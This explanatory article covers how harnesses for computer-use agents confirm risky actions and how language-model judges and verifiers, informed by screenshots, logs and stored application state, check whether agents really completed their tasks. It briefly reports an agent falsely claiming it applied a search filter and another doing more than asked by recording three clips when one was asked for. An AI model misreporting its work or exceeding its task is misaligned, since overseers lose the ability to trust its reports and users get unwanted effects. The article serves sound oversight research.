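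OpenAI's list of actions that always need confirmation at the time includes deleting local or cloud data, sending or posting anything to a third party, making financial transactions, and changing system settings. The agent can move and rename files without asking again if the user's original request allowed it. This is convenient but slightly risky, since a move can overwrite an older file of the same name. The harness could check for such a file first and ask only if it finds one.

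These rules describe effects, but an action call contains only a key. If a harness asked for confirmation before every Enter, it would interrupt the user for each new line, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading. If it never asked, the agent could send a chat message without confirmation. The harness can tell these cases apart by querying keyboard focus just before it sends the key. For example, Space needs confirmation if focus is on a Send button, but not if focus is in a paragraph of text.

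Some shortcuts are simple enough to block by name because they normally do the same thing whatever application is open. Hermes refuses the ones that log the user out, lock the screen, or empty the trash without asking for confirmation.

Anthropic recommends batching actions that don't depend on one another's visible results, and gives chained keyboard shortcuts as an example. This saves time, but the advice is less helpful for reviewers because a chain of shortcuts is also the kind of batch that leaves the least visible trace in the frames. A developer who follows the advice could still run a read-back after each shortcut that saves, sends or deletes something.

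### What automated judges gain from application state

Developers often use a language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Studies of these judges suggest how much information beyond the screen captures helps a reviewer, although the judges grade whole tasks rather than individual keystrokes.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 sessions by web agents built on four models for *AgentRewardBench*. They compared experts' decisions about whether each session had succeeded with those of 12 judges. No judge had a precision above 70%, so the experts considered at least 30% of the sessions each judge passed to be failures.

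They also varied what one judge, based on GPT-4o mini, could see of the final page. In every version, the judge also had the agent's steps and reasoning.

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The screenshot improved precision by only 3.8 percentage points, and adding the tree removed most of that gain. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one might make better use of that information.

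The same judge was very poor at detecting side effects, meaning unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences. At most 7.2% of its warnings were correct, whichever view it had. Silent keystrokes can cause such side effects, for example an unwanted save or deletion in a session that otherwise succeeds. Judges also tended to accept agents' claims. In one session, the judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter.

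*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge built by Microsoft researchers that checks every screenshot for evidence. It writes a list of criteria for the task, selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and scores the session once from the list of actions and again with the screenshots. The researchers compared it with two earlier judges on two sets of web sessions, one of 140 and one of 106. The table gives each judge's false positive rate, the share of failed sessions it passed, when all three use GPT-5.2.

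| Judge | Main evidence | 140 sessions | 106 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Screenshots and the agent's final answer | 10% | 28% |
| WebJudge | Up to five screenshots and all actions | 7% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | Screenshots chosen for each criterion, all actions and the final answer | 1% | 8% |

Unlike WebVoyager, WebJudge received the agent's actions, but the two also choose screenshots differently, so the small gap between them doesn't show how much an action log helps by itself. Rosset and colleagues attribute their judge's advantage to its design. That judge was also strict, rejecting nearly a third of the sessions that people considered successful.

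The people who supplied the reference answers for the 106 sessions worked from the recordings. If a save had failed without leaving a trace, they and the judge could both have missed it, and the study would have counted this as agreement. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers judges that work from continuous video. Such judges could catch a brief notice but not a change that never appeared on screen.

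Sun and colleagues, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, used a better reference for hidden effects. They compared judges with the official scoring programs of three benchmarks, which inspect the application's state after the agent finishes. One judge saw only the task and the final screenshot. Another wrote a script to check the application's state and ran it once. VeriCUA could combine screenshots with reads of files, databases and settings, and treated the agent's own report of success as a claim to check. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. These are their false positive rates:

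| Benchmark | Final screenshot | Single script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The scripts could read the application's state but passed almost as many failed sessions as the screenshot judge did. Access to the state doesn't help much if a script checks the wrong thing. In one AndroidWorld session, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Both simpler judges passed the session, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

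VeriCUA's rates look better partly because it can leave sessions undecided. It did so for between 18% and 30% of them, and Sun and colleagues counted those as failures. The official scores also contain errors. Sun and colleagues believe that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures.

In the most direct VeriCUA comparison, only the system's access changed. It ran on AndroidWorld with the screen alone and then with code that could also read stored state.

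| | Screen only | Screen and stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions decided | 45% | 82% |
| Successful sessions recognized | 57.6% | 87.9% |
| Failed sessions passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

The percentages in the second row correspond to 19 and 29 of 33 successful sessions. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an application's stored data. The sample is small, and VeriCUA's rules favour this result because they let stored data confirm a requirement and use screen evidence mainly as support. Even so, the result is good evidence that a reviewer who sees only the screen has to leave open many questions that reading a file would answer.

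None of the three studies reports results for key commands separately. A direct test would need pairs of sessions with the same frames and the same logged Ctrl+S, where the save worked in only one. A judge would have to read the file to tell which one.

### Three claims, checked three ways

Suppose an agent corrects a price in a spreadsheet and presses Ctrl+S. It then enters the stored password "maple-7-river" on a supplier's login page, and later emails the spreadsheet with Ctrl+Enter. For each command, the harness logs it, captures a frame and runs a read-back. The last column lists what could still be uncertain even with all three.

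| Claim | Frame | Log | Read-back | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the file | The new price is on the screen, and an unsaved-changes mark may have disappeared | The harness sent Ctrl+S, and when | The file had the old price before the key and has the new one afterwards | Whether an automatic save wrote the file first |
| The agent sent the message from the mail program | The compose window has closed, perhaps with a "Message sent" notice | The harness sent Ctrl+Enter, and when | The Sent folder contains the message, its recipients and the attachment | Whether the message reached the recipient |
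| The agent entered the password | The field contains 13 dots | The harness sent 13 characters from the stored supplier login | The field's value matches the stored password | Whether the website accepts the password, until the agent submits it |
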